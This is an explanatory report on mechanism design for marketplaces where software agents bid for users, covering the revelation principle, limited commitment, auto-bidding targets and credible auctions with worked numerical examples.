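# Designing marketplaces for AI agents when the revelation principle fails

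## What does the revelation principle say, and what does it take for granted?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write the rules of an auction, a market or a vote when participants know things that the rule-maker does not. A buyer knows what an item is worth to them, a contractor knows what a job would cost, and either may gain by misstating it. The revelation principle is the field's main tool for this problem. According to the principle, a trusted mediator can achieve whatever any set of rules can achieve when everyone acts in their own interest. The mediator does this by asking participants for their private information and making it worth their while to answer truthfully.

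The mediator is idealised. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) described an institution where every individual "communicates separately and confidentially with a trustworthy central mediator". In an online marketplace where software bids for people and firms, a company with its own interests replaces the mediator, and programs replace the individuals. Such marketplaces are a recent topic in the theory. In *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, Novikov (2026) dates the arrival of learning AI systems, both as participants in mechanisms and as designers of them, to 2023.

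### Mechanisms and truthful reports

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' messages into an allocation and payments. Each participant $i$ chooses a message $m_i$, and an outcome function $g$ assigns an outcome $g(m_1,\dots,m_n)$ to every combination of messages. A participant's type, $t_i$, is their private information, such as the value they place on an item or their cost of doing a task. Economists usually call the participants "agents". In this report, "agent" means only the software that reports or bids, "user" means the person or firm whose interests are at stake, and "platform" means the party that runs the mechanism.

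In a direct mechanism each participant reports their type and does nothing else. All other mechanisms are indirect. A shop with a posted price is one, since the customer only accepts or refuses, and so is a rising auction in which bidders signal at each price whether they are still in. The first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, also counts as indirect here, because a bid is a tactical choice and need not equal the bidder's value. (Lecture notes from a computer science course, Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025), class it as direct when the permitted bids coincide with the possible values. Nothing in the theorem depends on the label.)

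A direct mechanism is incentive-compatible when truthful reporting is each participant's best choice, and there are two strengths of this. Write $h$ for the rule that turns reported types into outcomes, $t_{-i}$ for everyone else's types and $u_i$ for participant $i$'s payoff. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility requires

$$u_i(h(t_i,t_{-i}),t_i) \ge u_i(h(t_i',t_{-i}),t_i)$$

for every true type $t_i$, every possible lie $t_i'$ and every set of reports by the others. Bayesian incentive compatibility requires the inequality only on average over the others' types, assuming that the others are truthful and that everyone agrees on how likely each type is.

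The second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, meets the stronger requirement. Suppose a bidder has value $v$, and let $p$ be the highest bid among the others. If $v$ is above $p$, bidding $v$ wins the item for a gain of $v-p$. Any other winning bid brings the same gain, since the winner's bid does not set the price, and a losing bid brings nothing. If $v$ is below $p$, bidding $v$ loses, and winning would mean paying more than $v$. But in a first-price auction, bidding $v$ never yields a gain, so every bidder has a reason to bid less.

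The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price idea to many items and to collective decisions. The platform picks the allocation with the greatest total reported value and charges each participant the loss they impose on the others. Suppose A values two items at 10 as a pair and at nothing separately, B values the first item at 7, and C values the second at 6. B and C win because their combined value of 13 exceeds A's 10. Without B, A would win the pair and the others would get a total value of 10. With B, they get 6, so B pays 10 − 6 = 4. By the same reasoning, C pays 10 − 7 = 3. Reporting truthfully is again a dominant strategy, but the platform collects only 7 for a pair that A would have bought for 10.

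VCG relies on payments in money that everyone values at face value. Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that, in a general setting without such payments, only trivial rules can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever the player's preferences. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) also points out that when VCG is used to decide on a shared project such as a bridge, the fees typically do not add up to the cost.

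### The theorem and its proof

The Academy credits Gibbard's voting paper with the first version of the revelation principle, for dominant strategies. Several researchers then independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium, in which each participant's strategy maximises their expected payoff given the others' strategies. One of them was Myerson (1977), in *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*, which became a journal article in 1979. The principle is that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium and every combination of types leads to the same allocation and payments as in the original.

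The proof constructs that direct mechanism by simulation. Let $s_i(t_i)$ be the message that participant $i$ sends in the old equilibrium when their type is $t_i$. The platform now does the following:

1. It asks every participant to report a type.
2. It works out the message $s_i$ that each participant would have sent in the old mechanism, had the reported type been the true one.
3. It applies the old rules to those messages and carries out the result.

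The new rule is therefore $h(t_1,\dots,t_n) = g(s_1(t_1),\dots,s_n(t_n))$. Gibbard's treatment of voting has the same form. Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, describes it as a game form combined with functions that turn each voter's preferences into a strategy.

If everyone is truthful, the outcome matches the old one by construction. Suppose that participant $i$, with true type $t_i$, reports $t_i'$ instead. The platform then plays $s_i(t_i')$ on that participant's behalf and everyone else's usual messages. The participant could already have sent $s_i(t_i')$ in the old mechanism, but would not have gained by it, because $s_i(t_i)$ was an equilibrium choice. So the lie brings no gain in the new mechanism either. Myerson (1981) argues in *Optimal Auction Design* that a bidder who could profit from lying to the seller could already have profited from "lying to himself". If the old strategies were dominant,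 the same comparison holds whatever the others do, so truthful reporting is dominant in the new mechanism.

An auction can have any number of rounds, fees and kinds of bid, so a seller looking for the best one can't check every design. The theorem let Myerson search over just two functions instead, one for who gets the item and one for who pays what, subject to the conditions that bidders are willing to take part and to be truthful. It also implies that if no truthful direct mechanism delivers an outcome, no other mechanism does either.

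### A first-price auction made truthful

Suppose a platform sells one item to two bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In a first-price auction, it is an equilibrium for both bidders to bid half their value. If one bidder does this, their bid is uniform between 0 and ½. A rival with value $v$ who bids $b$ in that range then wins with probability $2b$ and has an expected gain of $2b(v-b)$, which is greatest at $b=v/2$.

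The equivalent direct mechanism does the halving for the bidders. The platform asks for both values, gives the item to whoever reports the higher one, and charges the winner half of their report. Against a truthful rival, a bidder with value $v$ who reports $r$ wins with probability $r$ and has an expected gain of $r(v-r/2)$. The derivative with respect to $r$ is $v-r$, so the best report is $r=v$, which gives an expected gain of $v^2/2$, the same as in the first-price auction.

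| Rule | Each bidder submits | Price if values are 0.8 and 0.6 | Price if values are 0.8 and 0.2 | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | half their value | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| Its direct version | their value | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| Second-price auction | their value | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 |

The higher of the two values averages 2/3, and half of that is 1/3. The lower value also averages 1/3, which is what the second-price auction collects on average. The two amounts match because of a general result in Myerson's 1981 paper, the revenue equivalence theorem. When bidders have independent values and care only about expected profit, the seller's expected revenue depends only on who gets the item for each combination of values and on what a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to gain.

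The direct version of the first-price auction raises the same revenue as the second-price auction but is much less robust, because it is only Bayesian incentive-compatible. If the rival reports half their value instead of all of it, a bidder with value 0.8 does best to report 0.5, which is certain to win and earns 0.55, while reporting truthfully earns 0.4. In the second-price auction, 0.8 remains a best report. The platform must also choose the right fraction of the report to charge. With $n$ bidders of this kind, the equilibrium bid is $(n-1)/n$ of the value, so when a third bidder joins, the platform should raise the charge from half of the report to two thirds. If it still charged half, bidders would have a reason to exaggerate.

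Applying the revelation principle to some indirect auctions produces a second-price auction. In an example from the Brown University notes, the winner pays twice the second-highest bid, and bidding half one's value is a dominant strategy. If bidders instead report their values and the mechanism enters half of each as the bid, the result is the ordinary second-price auction.

A seller can earn more than one third by setting a reserve price, a minimum below which the item stays unsold. Myerson showed that when bidders are alike and their values follow a well-behaved distribution, the seller's best auction is a second-price auction with a reserve. If values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the item is of no use to the seller, the best reserve is ½ for any number of bidders. With two bidders, the item then goes unsold a quarter of the time, sells at the reserve half the time, and sells for an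 average of 2/3 the remaining quarter, so expected revenue is 5/12. The seller earns this extra revenue only by actually keeping the item when both bids are below ½, even though selling it at a low price would then be better than not selling it.

### What the proof assumes

The proof is short because it grants a great deal to the platform and to the participants:

- Binding commitment. The platform announces its rule before any report arrives and applies it afterwards. In the direct version of the first-price auction, it must charge 0.4 after reading a report of 0.8, and it must not use the 0.8 against the same bidder next week. A platform that cannot bind itself in this way has limited commitment.
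- Exact execution. The platform carries out the announced rule even where nobody would notice a departure from it.
- Private execution. Nobody learns another participant's report before sending their own.
- One designer. A single platform sets all the rules that the participants face.
- Free and unrestricted messages. Reporting a type costs nothing, although a bidder's values for every bundle of 20 items come to more than a million numbers. Everyone can also send any message. If the old mechanism demanded a document that only some types possess, a liar in the new one could get the outcome that the document used to protect.
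- Free computation. The platform can solve for everyone's equilibrium strategy and then find the right outcome. In auctions of bundles, even finding the allocation of greatest value is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all large cases.
- Equilibrium play. Participants play the equilibrium that the platform has in mind.
- Participants who know their own types and report for themselves.

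The incentive to report honestly depends on the mediator keeping each report private. In an example from Myerson's Nobel lecture, a seller values an object at either 0 or 80 and a buyer values it at either 100 or 20, with all four combinations equally likely. If the mediator always split the difference, a seller with value 0 would be tempted to claim 80, since the lie raises the expected profit from 30 to 45. The mediator can remove this temptation by sometimes refusing to let them trade. If the seller reports 0 and the buyer reports 100, they trade at 50. If the reports are 80 and 100, they trade at 80 with probability 5/6, and if they are 0 and 20, they trade at 20 with the same probability. The seller with value 0 now expects 33.33 from either the truth or the lie, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if that seller learns that the buyer has reported 100, the expected profit is 50 from the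 truth and 66.67 from the lie, so the seller will lie.

The revelation principle guarantees that telling the truth is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one, so even rational participants may end up in a different equilibrium. Myerson's 1981 paper describes an auction for two bidders whose values, 10 or 100, tend to move together. When both are honest, the seller earns 70 on average, the most that any auction could bring. But under the same rules, it is also an equilibrium for both bidders to always claim 10, and the seller then gives away the item and 20 in cash every time. Myerson could fix this auction by changing the payments, but the revelation principle doesn't guarantee that such a fix always exists.

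### Two senses of "fails"

People who say that the revelation principle fails may mean that one of its premises is false, so a designer who considers only truthful direct mechanisms will miss outcomes that other mechanisms can reach. Competition between designers has this effect. In *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) studied rival designers who privately tell different participants different things about how their mechanisms work, and found equilibrium outcomes that standard mechanisms cannot support. Limited commitment can have a similar effect, because a platform that will exploit whatever it learns may do better with rules that let it learn less.

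The other meaning is that the theorem holds but the direct mechanism it supplies is impractical or fragile. The halving rule above is fragile because it stops being truthful when the platform miscounts the bidders. A rising auction may suit bidders better than its direct counterpart because it is easier for them to say whether they would still buy at a given price than to say exactly what the item is worth to them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes direct mechanisms as an analytical device that lets the researcher solve an easy mathematical problem and then translate the answer back into a more realistic institution.

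If a premise of the revelation principle is false, the best truthful direct mechanism no longer marks the limit of what is possible, so the designer has to search a wider class of mechanisms. If the premises hold but the direct mechanism is impractical, that limit still stands, and the designer tries to get close to it with a simpler mechanism. The burden of communication and computation can fall into either case, depending on whether the analyst includes it in the model or sets it aside to deal with later.

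### From user to agent to platform

A firm, the user in this example, needs a contract translated by Friday. It tells its agent, a program built on a language model, the deadline, the quality it needs and the most it would pay. The agent sends a bid or a report to a platform, as do the agents of several translators, and the platform picks a translator and sets the price. The assumption that participants know their types and report for themselves is doubtful here, because the firm may have only a rough idea of its limit, it may distort what it tells the agent, and the agent may misread it. The agents choose the bids, so they are the ones who must play the equilibrium. Messages between agent and platform must be free and private, and the firm's limit must reach the platform accurately and stay hidden from the translators and their agents. The platform must keep its commitments, execute the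 mechanism exactly and do the heavy computation, though it may earn more by breaking its commitments. The assumption of a single designer fails if the agent can offer the same job on another platform.

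## What happens when the platform cannot promise to forget what it learns?

A seller can learn from a truthful report how much it could charge next time. The revelation principle excludes this danger by assuming binding commitment. A platform with limited commitment can bind itself for the current transaction but not for later ones, so participants who expect it to use what it learns have a reason to misreport from the start.

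### A two-period rental

Suppose a seller rents a machine to the same buyer for two periods and sets a price in each period. The machine is worth either 1 or 3 per period to the buyer, with equal chance, and its value is the same in both periods. The seller has no costs, and nobody discounts the future.

A seller who can commit does best by charging 3 both times. Only a buyer with value 3 rents, so the seller earns 6 half the time, or 3 on average. Charging 1 both times would bring in 2.

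Now suppose the seller announces the same two prices but can change the second later. If every buyer with value 3 accepted the first price, a refusal would show that the buyer's value is 1. The seller would then cut the second price to 1, because a buyer with value 1 won't pay 3. A buyer with value 3 who foresees this gains nothing by renting at 3 in both periods, but gains 2 by refusing once and then renting at 1. The seller's plan therefore fails because this buyer refuses the first price.

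For the first-period choice to reveal the buyer's value, renting must give a buyer with value 3 at least that gain of 2. At a first price of $p$, this buyer gains $3-p$ by renting and nothing later, because the seller now knows to charge 3, so $p$ can be at most 1. At a price of 1, a buyer with value 1 gains nothing from either choice, and the scheme relies on that buyer refusing. The seller then collects 1 and then 3 from the buyer with value 3, and 0 and then 1 from the buyer with value 1, for an average total of 2.5.

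The seller could instead rent to everyone at 1, learn nothing, and then charge 3 in the second period, for a total of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. If whoever sets the second price could not see what happened in the first period, that price would be 3 regardless. A buyer with value 3 would then have no reason to decline in the first period, and the seller would again earn 3.

| Scheme | First-period revenue | Second-period revenue | Total | Gain to a buyer with value 3 |
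|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to a price of 3 twice | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Full revelation at a first price of 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Rent to everyone at 1, then charge 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Hide the first period from the later seller | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

These figures compare particular schemes and do not establish the most that a seller without commitment could earn, but they do show that the seller gains from forgetting in this example. The buyer with value 3 is better off facing a seller who cannot commit, because that seller has to pay for information or go without it. This protection depends on the buyer thinking ahead. If the buyer's agent states the true value when asked, the seller can charge that value in both periods and earn 4 on average.

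### Reports that are honest only some of the time

Bester and Strausz (2001) show in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* that part of the revelation principle still holds when a designer who cannot fully commit faces a single participant. The designer can still use a mechanism that asks the participant to report its type, and telling the truth is still one of the participant's best choices, but the participant may not always do so.

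The rental example shows why a seller might want this. If the buyer's value is instead 3 with probability 2/3, a committed seller earns 4, and the two schemes without commitment earn 3 each. Now suppose the seller charges 3 in the first period and a buyer with value 3 accepts three quarters of the time, so that half of all buyers rent. A third of those who refuse have value 3, so in the second period the seller expects to earn 1 from each of them whether it charges 3 or 1, and it may as well charge 3. Waiting then no longer leads to a lower price, so a buyer with value 3 is indifferent between accepting and refusing, and is willing to randomise. The seller earns 1.5 in the first period and 2 in the second, for a total of 3.5.

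In the direct-mechanism version, a buyer who reports 3 gets the rental, a buyer who reports 1 does not, and buyers with value 3 report 1 a quarter of the time. Their lies help the seller by removing its temptation to cut the price. Partial honesty does not always help the seller, though, since with the original equal odds, the best scheme of this form at a first price of 3 earns only 2.25.

Type reports suffice because a message matters only through the belief it leaves the designer with. These beliefs must average out to the designer's initial belief, and with two types, any average of several beliefs can be rewritten as an average of just two of them. The designer can therefore drop the surplus messages and have the participant send the remaining two more often. This leaves the participant no worse off, because the participant was already indifferent between the messages in use. The designer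 doesn't lose either, as long as the original equilibrium was efficient, meaning the designer could not have earned more while leaving every type of participant equally well off.

*Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle* (Bester and Strausz, 2000) states in its abstract that direct mechanisms may be suboptimal with as few as two participants. *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Evans and Reiche, 2007) sets out the counterexample. A designer must pick a number after hearing from participant A, who has two equally likely types. The designer's ideal number is 0 for the first type and 2 for the second, while A's is 0.5 for the first and 1.5 for the second. Participant B has no private information and always wants 1. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the chosen number and their ideal, multiplied by ten for B.

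Suppose A can send "first type", "second type" or "no comment". In one equilibrium, each type of A declines to comment half the time and otherwise reports its type. The designer picks 0 after "first type", 2 after "second type" and 1 after "no comment". A is willing to randomise because it ends up 0.5 from its ideal either way. The designer loses 0.5 on average and B loses 5. With only two messages, this compromise is unavailable because A must reveal everything or nothing. B loses 10 if A reveals everything, and the designer loses 1 if A reveals nothing.

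Payments made in advance can repair this example, because B would pay the designer to make up for A's silence. Evans and Reiche prove that such payments restore the result whenever only one participant has private information, but they also show that it fails again when two do. In their second example, a mechanism with three messages for one participant gives the parties a total expected payoff of 13/8, which no mechanism with two messages for each participant can reach. The designer can get one participant to report honestly only by sometimes taking actions that it would not choose if it were sure of the other's type. The other participant therefore has to reveal its type only partly, and it cannot do so to the right degree with two messages. An auction is closer to this case than to the single-participant one, because nearly every bidder has private information.

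### Making the designer's knowledge part of the mechanism

In the example with odds of 2/3, the buyer did the randomising. Doval and Skreta (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, move it into the mechanism, which brings truthful reporting back. In their model the designer commits to the rules of the current period but chooses later rules afresh. The designer sees what the mechanism puts out but not what the participant puts in. Their replacement for the revelation principle says that any equilibrium outcome in this setting can also arise from a mechanism that works as follows:

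1. The participant privately reports a type $\theta$.
2. A disclosure rule draws a belief $\mu$, a probability for each possible type. It draws $\mu$ with probability $\beta(\mu\mid\theta)$.
3. An allocation rule chooses the current allocation and payment using $\mu$ alone, without looking at the report again.
4. The designer sees $\mu$ and the allocation, and then picks the next period's mechanism.

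The participant takes part and reports truthfully, and $\mu$ is the belief the designer should hold after seeing it. An ordinary direct mechanism is the special case in which $\mu$ always assigns probability one to the true type.

For the rental, let $q(\mu)$ be the chance of renting in the first period, $x(\mu)$ the payment, and $p_2(\mu)$ the second-period price. A buyer with value $\theta$ who reports $\theta'$ expects to gain

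$$U(\theta'\mid\theta)=\sum_{\mu}\beta(\mu\mid\theta')\left[\theta q(\mu)-x(\mu)+\max\{\theta-p_2(\mu),0\}\right].$$

The seller maximises revenue subject to four constraints:

- Truth-telling: $U(\theta\mid\theta)\ge U(\theta'\mid\theta)$ for every true value and every lie.
- Participation: $U(\theta\mid\theta)\ge 0$. A buyer who walks away gets nothing later either, because the seller can take the refusal as a sign of a high value and price accordingly.
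- Consistency with Bayes' rule: if $\mu_0$ is the seller's initial belief, then
$$\mu(\theta)=\frac{\mu_0(\theta)\beta(\mu\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\mu_0(\theta')\beta(\mu\mid\theta')}.$$
- Later optimality: $p_2(\mu)$ must be the price that a seller with belief $\mu$ would actually choose.

The scheme that earned 3.5 fits this form. A buyer with value 3 now always reports it truthfully. Three quarters of the time, the mechanism then rents the machine at 3 and the seller learns that the value is certainly 3. Otherwise it rents nothing and the seller learns only that there is a one-third chance of a 3. The same happens after every report of 1. The one-third belief is consistent with Bayes' rule, since (2/3 × 1/4) / (2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3) = 1/3. At that belief a second price of 3 is only just optimal, and a buyer with value 3 gains nothing by lying.

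The proof must handle two complications that do not arise in the simulation argument for the ordinary principle. First, a participant might base today's message on messages sent in earlier periods, which a mechanism that takes only a type as input would not capture. Doval and Skreta show that any such equilibrium has an equivalent one in which only the type and the public record matter, because old messages affect nobody's payoff and the designer never saw them. Second, the designer might use the mechanism's output for something other than information, such as randomising the allocation or coordinating what happens next. They use the allocation rule for the randomisation and a public lottery for the coordination, so the output can consist only of a belief.

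Letting the seller design what it learns from buyers can change which mechanism is best. Skreta (2006) studied a seller with one durable good and two periods to sell it, and found that posted prices are optimal among mechanisms that show the seller every message. Doval and Skreta later found that the seller can sometimes do strictly better by combining posted prices with rationing, so that some willing buyers go without in the first period. Because these buyers are still in the market, a high price is worth charging in the second period.

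Doval and Skreta (2021) prove in *Constrained Information Design* that an optimal mechanism needs no more beliefs than there are types when the seller's problem reduces to maximising virtual surplus (roughly, buyers' values minus the gains the seller must leave them). But the replacement principle covers only one privately informed participant and does not automatically extend to a marketplace with many bidders. It also still requires the platform to run the current mechanism faithfully.

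### Deleting data in place of a promise

The rental example suggests that a platform that cannot promise to ignore a record could delete it instead. It would have to delete more than the report. In Doval and Skreta's model, the designer never sees the report but still has a commitment problem because it sees the allocation. A record showing that a buyer rented at 3 reveals the buyer's value as well as a report of 3 would. To earn 3 in the original example, the seller must keep the report, the rental and the payment from whoever sets the next price. The seller would also have to delete any pricing model already fitted to those records.

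A platform that cannot promise to forget is also limited in how finely it can tailor its offers. Under full commitment, it can give each type a different deal and ignore what this reveals. Under limited commitment, as Doval and Skreta point out, the allocation can depend only on what the platform learns, so it must learn more to tailor its offers more finely.

A seller that promises to delete its records has a motive to break the promise, because looking at the record after the first period would raise its expected revenue in the second from 1.5 to 2. Buyers who suspect this will behave as they would without deletion. The policy therefore restores the committed outcome only if buyers can verify the deletion or have some other reason to trust it. Cryptographic privacy may help with this.

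### Auctions that the seller can run again

With limited commitment, a seller can lose money even when nobody submits a report. Myerson's optimal auction depends on the seller keeping the item when no bid reaches the reserve. But the seller learns from a failed auction that all the values are low, and wants to try again at a lower price. Bidders who expect this may wait for the lower price.

Coase raised the problem in 1972 for a monopolist selling a durable good. If the monopolist can revise its price frequently, it competes with its own future prices, and Coase argued that the price would quickly fall to cost. Later work confirmed this for stationary equilibria, in which buyers respond only to the current price. It also found other equilibria in which a seller facing a single buyer keeps prices high, because any deviation would trigger a collapse to the low-price equilibrium.

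*Auctions with Limited Commitment* (Liu, Mierendorff and colleagues, 2019) studies a seller facing several buyers. The seller holds a second-price auction in each period and must honour that period's reserve price, but can hold another auction if the item goes unsold. Everyone loses by waiting. With three or more buyers, and under mild conditions on how their values are distributed, the most the seller can earn as the gap between auctions shrinks towards zero is what it would earn by selling at once with no reserve above its own value for the item.

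Competition among buyers undermines the threat that kept the single-buyer monopolist from cutting its price. With one buyer, a price collapse leaves the seller with nothing, so fear of it can sustain high prices. With several, the seller can always get a decent price from an auction without a reserve, because the bidders compete, so it will not hold on to an unsold item.

With two buyers, the seller may be able to keep part of the benefit of a reserve. If the buyers' values are uniform between 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues calculate that the seller can earn at most 31/81 without commitment. The seller would earn 1/3 with no reserve and 5/12 with Myerson's committed reserve, so 31/81 recovers about 59% of the difference. To earn it, the seller starts with a reserve of 4/9, at which only buyers with values above 2/3 bid, and then lowers the reserve steadily towards zero. Slow price cuts let the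 seller extract more from eager buyers but delay the sale. For uniform values, the extra revenue outweighs the loss from delay only if the number of buyers is below $1+\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.4.

The loss from lacking commitment is modest here, and it shrinks as the number of bidders grows. With three buyers whose values are uniformly distributed, commitment would raise revenue from 1/2 to 17/32, or about 6%. But the theorem assumes that the number of buyers is known and that they all use the same strategy in equilibrium. Skreta's 2006 and 2015 papers allow a wider choice of mechanisms but only a fixed number of periods. According to Liu and colleagues, those papers find that the seller's best option is a sequence of standard auctions with reserve prices.

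### Bidding a target when the platform can move its reserves

A platform cannot auction an advertising slot again after the web page has loaded, but it may see advertisers' bids before it sets the reserve prices, which creates the same problem. Many advertisers do not tell the bidding software the most they would pay for a customer. They give it a target for the average cost per customer, and the software buys as many customers as it can within that average. This is puzzling under standard theory, and in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), both at Google, use the platform's commitment problem to explain why an advertiser interested only in profit would do it.

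In this model, the platform announces a reserve for a set of second-price auctions, the advertiser chooses between a value bid and a target, and the platform may then revise the reserve. If the platform can commit to the announced reserve, the two formats are equivalent, because the advertiser can choose a target that makes the software bid the true value. Without that commitment, the formats are no longer equivalent.

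Suppose 100 slots are for sale, each bringing one customer, and their owners' minimum prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A customer is worth 0.80 to the only advertiser. If the advertiser makes a value bid, the platform raises the reserve to that bid, so the advertiser pays what it bids, as in a first-price auction. The advertiser does best by bidding 0.40. It buys 40 slots at 0.40 each, so its profit is 16 and the auction's revenue is 16.

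If the advertiser submits the same 0.40 as a target, the platform earns an average of 0.40 per slot and wants to sell as many slots as possible. A reserve would raise the price of the cheap slots, so the software could buy fewer expensive ones before its average reached 0.40. With no reserve, the software buys the 80 cheapest slots at an average of 0.40, and the advertiser's profit and the platform's revenue both double to 32. A reserve of 0.20 would cut sales to about 75 slots and revenue to just under 30, so the platform has no reason to set one.

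In this example, the advertiser's best target is always half its value, so the platform can infer the value by doubling the target. The target still protects the advertiser because it limits what the platform can charge on average, and the model assumes that the platform honours this limit. The model has only one round, so it doesn't address what the platform might do with the inferred value later.

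With several competing advertisers, Mehta and Perlroth still prove that a profit-seeking advertiser who distrusts the platform prefers the target, provided the platform can adjust reserves separately for each slot and bidder. They could not determine how this affects the platform's revenue. Even with one advertiser, the platform does not always gain from the target. Suppose the total number of slots is 1 and the share available at a price $p$ or less is $1-1/p$ for prices above 1. An advertiser with a value of 100 then pays the platform 9 under a value bid and about 4.6 under a target.

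It is uncertain how much of the popularity of targets this explains. Mehta and Perlroth acknowledge other explanations: some advertisers may care more about volume than profit, and targets are easier to set and check. Repeated dealings, transparent reporting and outside audits can also give advertisers enough confidence to make value bids.

The advertiser's choice depends on what it believes about the platform, even if that belief is wrong. If advertisers' values are uniform between 0 and 1, a platform that can commit would set a reserve of 0.50. An advertiser who wrongly expects the platform to drop that reserve will submit the target of 0.40 and buy nothing. A platform that keeps its word but cannot convince advertisers of this would therefore do better to announce no reserve.

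## Can the platform break its own rules without being noticed?

Two bidders in a sealed second-price auction bid 10 and 6. Under the rules, the winner pays 6, but the platform charges 9.50. The winner sees a price below their own bid, as they would if the other bid had been 9.50. The loser sees only that they lost, as they should have. Neither bidder sees any sign of the overcharge, which earns the platform an extra 3.50.

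This section considers a platform that breaks the rules of the current transaction. The revelation principle excludes this possibility by assuming that the platform executes its rules exactly. The problem differs from limited commitment, where the platform follows the current rules but later exploits what it has learned.

Overcharging the winner of a second-price auction is a practice older than online markets. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who ran second-price auctions by mail and had charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when it was far above the next-highest bid. If the platform always charges the winner's full bid, the auction is effectively a first-price auction, and bidders who expect this will bid less than their values. When revenue equivalence holds, the platform then earns no more on average than it would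 from an honest second-price auction. It gains from cheating only while the bidders are fooled, and afterwards they can no longer simply bid what the item is worth to them.

### Safe deviations and credible mechanisms

Akbarpour and Li model a platform that contacts bidders one at a time, as if by telephone. A bidder observes their own exchange with the platform, whether they win, and what they pay. Let $S^*$ be the platform's strategy of following the announced rules and $S$ any other strategy. Write $o_i(S,t)$ for everything bidder $i$ observes when the platform plays $S$, the bidders' types are $t$, and the bidders play their equilibrium strategies. Then $S$ is a safe deviation if, for every bidder $i$ and every combination of types, there are some types $t_{-i}'$ of the other bidders for which

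$$o_i(S,(t_i,t_{-i}))=o_i(S^*,(t_i,t_{-i}')).$$

In other words, whatever happens to a bidder has an innocent explanation. A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation earns the platform more, on average over the bidders' types, than following the rules:

$$\mathbb{E}_t[u_0(S^*,t)]\ge \mathbb{E}_t[u_0(S,t)]\quad\text{for every safe } S,$$

where $u_0$ is the platform's payoff.

Bidders can have innocent explanations that contradict each other. In the opening example, the winner supposes that the other bid was 9.50, and the loser knows that it was 6. They could expose the platform by sharing what they know. Akbarpour and Li prove that when bidders share information in groups, the platform's set of safe deviations can shrink but not grow. Each explanation must also rely on a bid that someone could have made. If all bids were whole numbers, a charge of 9.50 would expose the platform, but a charge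 of 9 would not.

The definition applies beyond auctions. Suppose a platform passes a seller's price on to a buyer and takes a 10% commission if the buyer accepts. When the seller asks for 100, the platform can quote 120 and keep the extra 20. The buyer thinks the seller asked for 120, and the seller receives the right amount for a sale at 100.

### The trilemma

Akbarpour and Li's main result concerns three properties that a platform might want:

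- Static: the platform asks each bidder for one message and tells them nothing beforehand about what the others have done.
- Strategy-proof: each bidder has a strategy that is best whatever the others do.
- Credible: the platform has no profitable safe deviation.

An optimal auction, one that maximizes expected revenue when participation is voluntary, can have any two of these properties but not all three.

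The theorem assumes a single item, a seller whose cost is known (and set to zero), and an auction in which only the winner pays. Bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution, which must be regular. This means that the virtual value

$$v-\frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}$$

rises with $v$, where $F(v)$ is the probability that a value is at most $v$ and $f$ is the density. The best reserve is the value at which this expression equals the seller's cost. For values uniform between 0 and 1 the virtual value is $2v-1$, which gives the reserve of ½ that Myerson found.

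| Auction with the best reserve | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Ascending (English) | no | yes | yes |
| Descending (Dutch) | no | no | yes |

The impossibility proof has two steps. The first is to show that the winner's payment in a credible static auction can depend only on the winner's own message. If a winner who sent a given message might pay either 6 or 9.50, depending on the other bids, the platform could charge 9.50 every time without the winner knowing, so the auction would not be credible.

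Now suppose the auction is also strategy-proof. Then the payment cannot depend on the winner's own message either, because a bidder with several winning messages would always choose the cheapest. The price is therefore fixed in advance, and every bidder willing to pay it will send whichever message is most likely to win. But an optimal auction has to give the item to the bidder with the highest value, and these messages do not reveal who that is.

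The first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what they should pay. The platform could sell to a lower bidder or keep the item, but it would earn less. Akbarpour and Li show that no other static auction is both optimal and credible if only winners pay. Without that condition, other static auctions are also optimal and credible, including auctions with entry fees and some in which losers also pay their bids.

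In the ascending auction, the platform raises the price step by step and asks each bidder to accept or quit. Suppose two bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, so that the best reserve is 5, and one of them quits at 6. The other should win at about 6. The platform could pretend that the rival is still bidding and ask for 7, but it knows only that the remaining bidder's value is between 6 and 10. The bidder accepts 7 with probability 3/4; otherwise the bidder quits and the item goes unsold. Lying therefore earns the platform 5.25 on average, less than the 6 it would get by being honest.

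This deterrent works only above the best reserve. If the platform had promised to start the auction at zero and one bidder quit at 3, a fake bid that pushed the price to 5 would succeed with probability 5/7 and earn about 3.57 on average, rather than 3. The general proof relies on the ascending auction being optimal. Under any safe deviation, a bidder still does best by staying in until the price reaches their value. So if a safe deviation were profitable, the platform could announce it as the rule, bidders would behave the same way, and the platform would earn more than the optimal auction, which is impossible.

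The trilemma is a second way the revelation principle fails. A designer who considers only direct mechanisms can have a platform that will keep its word or bidders who have a dominant strategy, but not both. An ascending auction offers both, but if the platform simulates it by collecting everyone's values at the start, as in the proof of the revelation principle, the result is a second-price auction. The allocation and prices are the same, but the platform now knows how high it could raise the winner's price.

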